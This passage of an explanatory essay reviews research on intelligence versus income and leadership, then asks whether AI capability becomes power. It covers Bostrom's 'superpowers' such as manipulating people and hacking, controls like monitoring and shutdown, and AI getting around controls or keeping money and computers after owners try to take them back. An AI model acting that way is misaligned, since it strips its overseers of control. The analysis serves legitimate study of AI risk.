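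Terviö then studied Finland and Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. They again report that ability rises fastest with earnings among the highest earners, according to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). They also report that top earners' scores varied less than other people's and were hardly ever very low.

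Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. The countries may draw the line between earnings and investment income differently, which would matter most for the highest earners. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) similarly points out that wages leave out business owners' profits. Another possibility is that some future top earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test. The blogger persistentruminator suggests in *IQ & Income* that the plateau may disappear about 20 years into a career. But the main Swedish and Finnish results both cover men aged about 35 to 45, so career stage is unlikely to explain the difference.

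The studies' results therefore differ on whether the top 1% of earners are more intelligent than the next 9%. In each study, top earners average about one standard deviation above the mean, a level that about one person in six exceeds. Even in Finland, only 29% of the top 1% scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. A very high income makes above-average intelligence likely, but not exceptional intelligence.

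### Chief executives and other leaders

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same kind of military data for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. Besides taking the intelligence test, each man was interviewed by a psychologist, who rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The researchers call this rating non-cognitive ability. The table shows where the median CEO of a large company (assets of at least $1.3 billion) ranked among Swedish men.

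| Measure | Share of men below him |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 83% |
| Non-cognitive ability | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| Best combination of the three | 95% |
| Income (compared with the population) | 99.9% |

The combination gives each trait the weight that best predicts who becomes a chief executive: 58% for non-cognitive ability, 31% for intelligence and 12% for height. Half of these executives were in the top 5% on this measure, so men in the top 5% were 19 times as likely as other men to run a large company. But the study's figures imply about 145 such executives, so only about one in 900 men in the top 5% ran a large company.

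The traits explain very little of these executives' pay. The heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still earned 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for all three traits. Economists have suggested that pay can be far more unequal than ability because a slightly better decision is worth more in a larger company, so the largest companies may pay a lot for a small advantage. A 1% increase in value is $10,000 for a company worth $1 million and $100 million for one worth $10 billion.

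Studies of other kinds of leader also find a modest link with intelligence. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in some groups. Leadership correlated more strongly with perceived intelligence than with test scores. Groups may choose leaders partly for appearing clever, or people may assume their leaders are clever.

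Very high intelligence may make leaders less effective. Fradera (2017) describes a study by John Antonakis and colleagues that found signs of this among 379 mid-level leaders in private companies, whose average IQ was 111. If their scores varied as much as the general population's, only about 20 had an IQ above 135, so the study provides little evidence about exceptionally intelligent people.

### Who gets into office

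Politicians have to want the job and win votes. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked records of more than 200,000 Swedish candidates to data on the whole population. For men born between 1951 and 1980, the data included military scores for intelligence and leadership on a scale from 1 to 9, with population averages just above 5.

| Group | Intelligence | Leadership | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
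|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |

Doctors had the highest intelligence scores, but company heads earned three times as much and controlled the work of far more people. Dal Bó and colleagues write that academics "lack leadership", although academics scored above the population average for it. Scores also don't closely match the power of an office. Swedes commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, but members of parliament score slightly higher on both tests.

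Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their brothers to test whether privileged family backgrounds explained the politicians' high scores. Elected politicians scored higher than their brothers, and the gap was 70% as large as their lead over the general population in intelligence and 78% as large in leadership. Family background therefore can't explain most of the difference. The comparison doesn't prove that intelligence wins elections, though, because more intelligent brothers may also be more interested in politics.

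In Sweden, the fathers of municipal councillors had incomes much like those of the population as a whole, whereas the fathers of doctors and heads of large companies were richer. Sweden may be unusual, because parties there pay for most campaigning with public money and candidates spend very little of their own. Where candidates need to raise a lot of money, family wealth and connections probably matter more.

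### Why the link is real but loose

Success may depend on several traits whose effects multiply. In 1957 William Shockley, one of the two future Nobel laureates whom Terman's study had rejected, used this idea to explain why some scientists publish so much more than others. He listed eight abilities, such as finding a good problem, knowing when to stop and writing up the results. If their effects multiply, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

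In such a model, a serious weakness can matter more than a great strength. The table gives invented scores for a scientist with exceptional talent but almost no funding.

| | Talent | Persistence | Communication | Funding | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 19 | 200 |
| With twice the talent | 16 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 27 | 400 |
| With ordinary funding | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 23 | 1,000 |

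If success depends on the product of the scores, giving the scientist ordinary funding helps much more than doubling the scientist's talent. Funding starts so low that raising it to an ordinary level multiplies the product by five, while doubling talent only doubles it. Doubling talent would help more if success depended on the sum.

This model also explains why each trait has only a modest correlation with success. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Suppose that n independent factors contribute to this sum and that each has variance v. The sum then has variance nv, and its covariance with any one factor is v, so the correlation between them is

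r = v / √(v · nv) = 1/√n

If success depended only on eight independent, equally important factors, each would correlate with it at about 0.35. With 25 factors, each would correlate at 0.20, the same as the correlation between intelligence and income in Strenze's table. The real factors are neither independent nor equally important, but the example shows that a trait can affect everyone's success and still be a poor predictor of who succeeds.

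Few top earners in Finland and Norway have very low scores, which fits the idea that a severe weakness can hold someone back. The multiplicative model also correctly predicts that a few people earn far more than everyone else, but the same pattern can arise when early success leads to more success. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose roughly in a straight line with each trait, so the model may not apply well within that group.

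Some of the other factors have nothing to do with ability. In Strenze's table of predictors, parents' income has a correlation of 0.20 with a person's own income, the same as intelligence in general samples. Ganzach (2011) followed the wages of people who had left education after exactly 12 years and found that family background affected their starting pay, while intelligence mainly affected how quickly it rose. Families can also pass on control of companies. In the Swedish company data, the heads of family firms run by a founder or an heir scored about half a standard deviation lower in intelligence than those of non-family firms. Thijs Bol, one of the researchers on the Swedish earnings study, told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably plays a major role too.

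Many able people also want something other than money or power. Among Swedish men with a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company, only a third were in management, while others had become engineers, doctors or teachers. But different goals can't be the whole explanation. That third came to about 18,000 men, more than 100 for every job heading a large company, so most of them couldn't have had one however able they were.

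### Jones's comparison of people and nations

In his 2015 book *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones argues that test scores matter much more for a nation's prosperity than for an individual's income. In his research, one extra IQ point goes with roughly 1% higher wages for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average goes with roughly 6% higher output per worker. A ten-point difference therefore goes with about 10% higher wages for the individual and about 80% higher output per worker for the country.

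Jones attributes the gap to *spillovers*, the benefits one person's ability brings to others. He argues that people with higher scores tend to save more, which funds more equipment in everyone's workplace. He also argues that they are more likely to cooperate and to vote for policies that help the economy grow. He draws too on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, in which one mistake can ruin a whole product. The theory is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

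Suppose a product requires ten workers, each of whom does their part correctly 90% of the time. All ten parts are correct only 35% of the time. If one worker becomes perfect, this rises to 39%, but if all ten improve to 99%, it rises to 90%. Each worker's skill is worth more when the others are skilled too, so a country could gain far more from a general improvement than one worker would gain from improving alone.

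Critics of this research point out that many studies of national IQ rely on figures compiled by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen. The two often used small or unrepresentative samples and estimated many countries' scores from those of their neighbours. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children with developmental disabilities in Spain. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies and estimated an average IQ of about 80 for sub-Saharan Africa, compared with Lynn and Vanhanen's estimate of about 70. Jones replies that international school tests in mathematics and science show a similar link with prosperity. Those tests use better samples, but they include fewer poor countries and partly measure the quality of schools.

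Even accurate data might show that prosperity raises scores. Richer countries can afford better food, health care and schools, and average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century as living conditions improved. Institutions can also greatly affect a country's wealth. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, yet South Koreans are now many times richer, and it is hard to attribute most of that gap to a difference in ability from before the division.

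Part of Jones's contrast could also arise even if nobody's ability benefited anyone else. Individual incomes depend heavily on luck, which mostly cancels out in averages over millions of people. IQ and income can therefore correlate much more strongly across countries than across individuals. Averaging out luck doesn't make the relation steeper, though, so it doesn't explain why each IQ point goes with a much larger percentage increase in income across countries. The steeper relation is Jones's better evidence, but good schools and government could also produce it by raising both scores and incomes.

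People who move from a poor country to a rich one often earn several times as much for similar work, which shows how much income depends on surroundings. But they gain better laws and equipment as well as able colleagues, so we can't tell from migration alone how much of the increase comes from other people's ability. Researchers could test this better by raising ability in some regions and not others, for example by treating a nutritional deficiency, and checking whether wages also rose for untreated people in the treated regions.

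### Influence through ideas

A person's income can be a very poor measure of their influence when other people get most of the benefit from their work. This is clearest for inventors and scientists. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Intelligence does help people become inventors, but the chance is still small. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median.

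Someone with a narrow ability can have great influence. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan lost his college scholarship for neglecting every subject except mathematics, and he never ran an institution or held political office. Yet mathematicians have used his work for more than a century, and in 1985 Bill Gosper used one of his formulas to calculate 17 million digits of π. Ramanujan's influence depended on other people from the beginning. He sent his results to several mathematicians in England before G. H. Hardy recognised their value and brought him to Cambridge.

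Ideas can also go unnoticed for decades. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists paid them little attention until 1900, 16 years after his death. By then other researchers had done similar experiments and reached the same conclusions. Genetics might therefore have developed at about the same time without him, in which case he made less difference than his fame suggests. Similarly, people in power may make less difference than they seem to, since another executive or minister might have made the same decision.

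Someone who has an influential idea may have no authority over how it is used. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. About 70 scientists on the bomb project signed it, but President Truman probably never saw it.

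We therefore need different evidence for influence through ideas and for control over decisions. For ideas, we can look at whether others use the person's work and how soon they would probably have managed without it. For decisions, we can look at what money the person can spend, whom they can appoint or dismiss, and whether anyone can overrule them.

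## From AI capability to influence in the world

People's intelligence is only loosely linked to their income or to whether they hold office, as the previous chapter showed. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether an AI system's abilities will be linked just as loosely to its influence.

### Patel's argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people confuse intelligence with power. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as being able to achieve goals in many different domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel's argument from there has five steps:

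1. If intelligence means achieving goals, the most powerful people are the most intelligent, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
2. If intelligence means abstract ability, such as manipulating concepts or rotating shapes, the most powerful people don't have the most of it.
3. Power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together.
4. Companies are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and skill at those tasks has no strong link with power.
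5. We should therefore expect automated firms to outcompete other firms in ordinary ways, and not a single AI to outthink everyone.

The first two steps show why we need to stick to one definition. If intelligence means success at achieving goals, a highly intelligent AI is powerful by definition, but proving a theorem isn't enough for a model to count as highly intelligent. If it means abstract ability, the theorem is good evidence of intelligence, but we need separate evidence that intelligence leads to power. We could avoid the conclusion about Stalin by comparing people who start with equal resources, since he had an army and a secret police. But we still wouldn't know how much power a clever AI would get.

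Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract ability than with height. The Swedish chief executives in the previous chapter, however, stood out more for intelligence than for height, although running a company is very different from running a country. Someone with an IQ of 70 also seems very unlikely to win a presidential election, so intelligence probably matters at least up to some level.

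Even if intelligence mattered a lot for gaining power, most rulers wouldn't be geniuses, and physicists wouldn't be running the world. Suppose power and intelligence correlated at 0.5, which is higher than any correlation in the previous chapter's table of success. Someone with one-in-a-million power, 4.75 standard deviations above average, would have an expected intelligence about 2.4 standard deviations above average. About 8,700 people in every million would be more intelligent than that.

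For the third step, Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire, so Patel thinks ability matters more for groups than for individuals. He bases this on Jones's claim about nations, but there are other plausible explanations for the pattern Jones describes.

### Copies and social skills

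If power comes from getting many people to work together, an AI system may be able to use copies of itself instead. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a developer with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of a model, identical except for what each is working on. These copies could share the same goals from the start, whereas a human ruler has to combine people with different skills and interests. Patel's evidence about groups may therefore be a reason to expect more influence from AI.

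However, identical copies also share weaknesses. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of a model each have the same 60% chance but all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Copies also needn't cooperate, since two that work for rival companies may bargain against each other.

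AI systems may also learn the social skills that help people gain power. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. His fourth step describes how companies train models now, which they could change. Some kinds of persuasion are easy to score, since a program can record whether a customer bought something or a voter made a donation. In the earlier training experiments, practising conversation made a small model much better at it, so we shouldn't assume that future models will lack social skill.

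Being persuasive is different from having authority. An AI system can't stand for election, and it will usually need a person or company to sign contracts and own property for it. It could have great influence through such a person, but only while that person cooperates.

Patel's last step also depends on how far the best system is ahead of the rest. If many firms can buy similar models, competition will limit what any of them can do. If one firm has a far better model and keeps it to itself, it may outcompete everyone because its AI outthinks them, and the two outcomes Patel contrasts become hard to tell apart.

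### The older case that intelligence brings power

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence* that people greatly underestimate what intelligence can do. The essay appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped found. He points out that our ancestors had no claws, armour or venom, yet humans went on to build nuclear weapons and walk on the Moon. He mocks people who say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". To those who ask where an AI would get money, he replies that human minds invented money.

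Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that came before his book of the same name. He attributes humanity's dominance to its brains, which he says also made complex social organisation possible. If he is right, the authority and trust that Patel emphasises are partly products of intelligence.

The comparison with other animals is good evidence that a large enough difference in mental ability can matter more than strength. Correlations among people may be a poor guide to the effects of such a large difference, because people differ much less from one another than from other animals. But humans have had brains much like today's for most of their roughly 300,000 years, and for nearly all that time they lived in small groups with simple tools. Reaching the Moon took knowledge that people had built up over thousands of generations.

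AI systems start with much of that knowledge, so they may need far less time. But people already own the money, land and computers, whereas the first people to use money didn't have to get it from a more powerful species.

Yudkowsky's essay also lists several things that intelligence might one day provide, including a visit to Mars, a cure for cancer and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Of these three, only the proof exists so far. This is only weak evidence that they require separate abilities, because a cure for cancer would take years to test even if a model had already thought of it.

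Bostrom's 2014 book describes how an AI might turn ability into control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to one chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help:

- improving its own intelligence;
- planning strategy;
- manipulating people;
- hacking;
- developing technology;
- making money.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it is well beyond the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This is a much higher standard than beating the best human expert, and it rises as everyone else gets better AI. In his scenario, an AI becomes better than its makers at improving itself and uses this ability to gain the other superpowers.

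### Separating capability from power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that human power comes from tools more than from raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as people a thousand years ago, but they can do far more. Narayanan and Kapoor call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" "slippery concepts" and use the concepts of capability and power instead (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

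Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, and think controlling it will make up a growing share of human work. An organisation could monitor a system, give it access only to what it needs for a task, or have it shut down automatically when something goes wrong. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who think more capable systems inevitably become more powerful approach safety by looking for ways to avoid losing control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power those systems get.

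They also doubt that tests are a good measure of usefulness. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam but that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

Capability is different from power, since a highly capable model on a disconnected computer can do very little. It is harder to predict whether greater capability will lead to more power in practice. A company can save time by letting a model act without asking permission, so competition may lead companies to relax their controls. Some capabilities, such as hacking, can also be used to get around controls. Researchers can partly test whether capability will lead to power by measuring how often capable models get past realistic restrictions.

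### How unevenness limits value at work

Even when people are free to use a model for anything, they may not know which tasks it does well. The economist Joshua Gans analyses this problem in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He arranges tasks along a line, with scattered points where the AI knows the right answer. Between two such points, the AI has to estimate. The correct answer wanders randomly as we move along the line, so the estimate gets worse further from the known points. If a task lies at distance a from one known point and b from the next, then

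expected squared error = ab / (a + b)

The error is largest in the middle of the gap, and in a gap of length L it averages L/6.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose half the spans between pylons are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average they experience is

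0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. If known points are scattered at random, the average gap that users experience is twice the average gap.

Gans then works out whether the AI is worth using. Using it for a task is worth 1 minus the squared error divided by q, where q is larger when mistakes matter less or are easy to catch. Not using it is worth 0. Take q = 1, so that the AI is worth using if the average gap the user experiences is under 6 metres. Three cases give different results:

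- Someone who uses the AI for every task gets 1 − 6.8/6 = −0.13 on average, so they would do better without it.
- Someone who knows where the short spans are, and uses the AI only there, gets 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 on a fifth of the tasks, or 0.13 averaged over all of them.
- If a better AI has twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. Using it for everything is then worth 1 − 3.4/6 = 0.43.

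Either a better model or better knowledge of its weaknesses can make AI worth using. But even with twice as many pylons, users still spend 80% of their time on the longer spans, so AI can keep failing in surprising ways as its average performance improves.

The bridge example exaggerates the problem with benchmarks, because a benchmark averages over questions, not gaps. A benchmark that fairly sampled a user's tasks would give the right average. The more careful result in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a revised version of the paper, is that an organisation does worse than the benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it uses the AI for most are the ones the AI handles worst.

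Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of letters and 30% of contracts. Its error rate is 16% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 24.4% for a firm whose work is 80% contracts and 7.6% for one whose work is 80% letters. Unevenness can therefore make a model more useful than its score suggests. Gans recommends that developers publish scores for each kind of task so that organisations can do this calculation themselves.

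### One weak step in ten

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses such jobs by multiplying the quality of each step, as in Kremer's theory from the previous chapter. If an AI does nine steps with 99% reliability and one with 50%, its errors are independent, and nobody checks the work, it will get the whole job right only about 46% of the time.

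| Change | Chance that the whole job is right |
|---|---|
| None | 45.7% |
| One strong step becomes perfect | 46.1% |
| All nine strong steps become perfect | 50.0% |
| The weak step improves to 99% | 90.4% |
| A person does the weak step with 95% reliability | 86.8% |

The average reliability of the ten steps is 94%, but the AI fails at the job more than half the time. Perfecting one of the strong steps barely helps, because the chance of success can't be higher than the reliability of the weakest step. A developer who wants a model to be useful for this job should therefore work on the weak step, even if improving a strong one would produce a more impressive score.

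A person can still get the job done if they know which step is weak and can do it well without spending more time than the AI saves. A program can also help if it detects every failure at that step and makes the AI try again. Seven independent attempts will then include a success more than 99% of the time. But retrying won't help with cases where the AI always fails. And if failures look just like successes, someone has to check everything, which may take as long as doing the job without AI.

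Gans and Goldfarb also argue that when AI takes over some steps of a job, workers' pay can rise, because they have more time for the other steps and may do them better. Estimates that simply average how many of a job's tasks AI can do will therefore overstate job losses. Firms may also adopt AI suddenly, even if it improves gradually, because it can be worth automating several steps together but not one at a time.

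The order of the steps matters as well. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job in which people do some steps and AI does others, either with human help or in unbroken chains. Suppose a job has six steps that each take a person ten minutes. AI can do the second and fourth, but a person needs 12 minutes to check its work each time it hands the job back. With AI, the job takes 40 + 24 = 64 minutes, longer than the 60 a person would need alone. If AI learns the third step too, it can do three steps in a row with one check, so the job takes 30 + 12 = 42 minutes and AI becomes worth using for all three steps.

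Demirer and colleagues present evidence that fits their model. AI tends to carry out adjacent steps, and people use it less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered. These findings are about where people use AI, so they don't show how much more anyone produces. But they are a reason to consider how a system's strengths are arranged within a job, as well as how many it has.

### What has happened so far

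So far, AI has affected the US economy mainly through spending on AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the actual economy with one without the data-centre boom. It estimates that building and equipping data centres had raised US output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or by about 0.6% when combined with the accompanying rise in share prices, which made people richer and more willing to spend.

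The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres and their contents was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and Furman assumed that 75% of this went on imports, which don't add to US output. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 ranged from about zero to 92%, largely because economists treated imports differently.

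Neither of Furman's figures is evidence that AI does useful work. His calculation leaves out productivity, so it would give the same answer if the data centres were idle. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Official productivity figures don't show a clear effect either. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares two measures of productivity growth for the year to the first quarter of 2026. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5%, but productivity grew by only 0.07% once economists accounted for the amount of equipment and how hard people and machines were working. A single year's figure is uncertain, and this one ends before most of the AI advances of 2026, but it makes a large effect on the whole economy by early 2026 unlikely.

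AI may have had larger effects in particular industries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that call centres employ 5.3% fewer people worldwide than at their peak in December 2023. Employment fell year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing.

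The timing fits AI chatbots as a cause, and the comparison with other office jobs makes a general slump an unlikely explanation. But another change specific to call centres could be the cause, such as customers switching to apps and websites. Comparing similar companies that adopted chatbots at different times would give better evidence.

The data also conflict. Rogelberg's Fortune article *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reported that overseas call-centre employment was still growing fast, but Revelio Labs found stagnation or decline in middle-income countries as well. Companies may be moving jobs abroad while total employment falls, but this wouldn't fully explain Revelio's finding.

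People still do much of the work in customer support. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) cites a report by Cresta in which AI resolved 9% of conversations alone, while 76% involved both AI and people. Cresta sells AI for call centres, so its customers may not be typical. But the figures are what we would expect if AI handles the routine parts of a conversation and people take over where it is weak.

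### Who holds the influence

A model can affect millions of people without controlling how it is used. If a company replaces its call-centre workers with a chatbot, the chatbot's abilities make the change possible, but the managers make the decision and the owners get the savings.

Shareholders have already gained a great deal from AI. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Those companies' shareholders have more money to spend and invest, regardless of what the models do later.

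High share prices, however, don't show that investors expect AI to have enormous influence. In a conversation published in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026), Furman says that even a fairly small chance of Anthropic taking over everything could justify its valuation. Another economist, Jared Bernstein, puts the industry's revenue at a little under $300 billion and estimates that it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its planned spending.

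Users may get more of the benefit than developers. Furman notes that people can easily switch from Claude to ChatGPT, and that older models are good enough for most purposes. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he says that having the best model matters for cybersecurity, military espionage, and who gets rich, but that the economy as a whole depends much more on how people use AI in their jobs.

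Influence is harder to assign when people rely on a model's decisions. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loans. If an officer studies each recommendation and often rejects it, the officer has most of the influence. If the officer approves 500 recommendations a day without reading them, the model's recommendations in effect determine who gets a loan, even though the officer signs the forms. The bank still has final control if it can change the rules or replace the model, but it would have much less if nobody there still knew how to assess a loan.

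We can measure this by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many of them people catch, or by removing the model for a week and seeing whether the bank can cope. These tests would be especially useful for the automated firms that Patel expects. Their owners may have complete legal control while AI makes nearly all the decisions, so saying that firms will outcompete one another doesn't settle whether people will control them in practice.

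### When one ability could be enough

A narrow ability could give an AI system great influence if the ability produced something that the system or its user could exchange for other kinds of power. Hacking, for example, can provide money, secrets and computing power. But the system would need access to valuable targets, and it would have to act before defenders, who may have similar AI, could stop it. A mathematical proof would be much harder to exchange for power, because once someone publishes it, everyone can use it.

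Automating AI research could have an even larger effect, because the product is a better AI, which may have abilities the AI doing the research lacked. If several conditions were met, a system that could do only AI research might therefore lead to one that could do many other things.

First, AI would have to speed up nearly all of the research, including the slow parts. If it did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go ten times as fast. If half the time were spent waiting for training runs that AI couldn't shorten, research would go at most twice as fast, however capable the AI was.

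Second, each improvement would have to make further improvements easier. Suppose every advance leads to another that is g times as large. If g is less than 1, the total improvement is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

times the first advance. That is twice the first advance if g = 0.5 and ten times if g = 0.9. If g is 1 or more, progress continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. Nobody knows what g is for AI research, and it could fall as the easier ideas run out.

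Third, the improvements would have to extend beyond AI research. The training experiments in an earlier chapter suggest that some would, but that models may need practice at certain kinds of task. Some of that practice might involve slow experiments or years of dealing with people. Finally, someone would have to give the new systems money, computers or decision-making power, unless the systems could get these for themselves.

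If AI research is meeting the first two conditions, progress should speed up even when a laboratory's staff and computing power stay the same. Faster progress alone wouldn't show this, because laboratories have also been buying more chips. If the third condition holds, new models should improve quickly at tasks their developers didn't train them for or choose as tests, including tasks that are hard to score. If gains stay in coding and mathematics, or stop when the supply of new chips stops, large influence by this route is less likely.

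Even if all of this happened, the influence might belong to the company that owned the systems. To find out, we would have to see what happened when the company and its systems came into conflict. A system would clearly have influence of its own if it kept control of money or computers after its owners tried to take them back.
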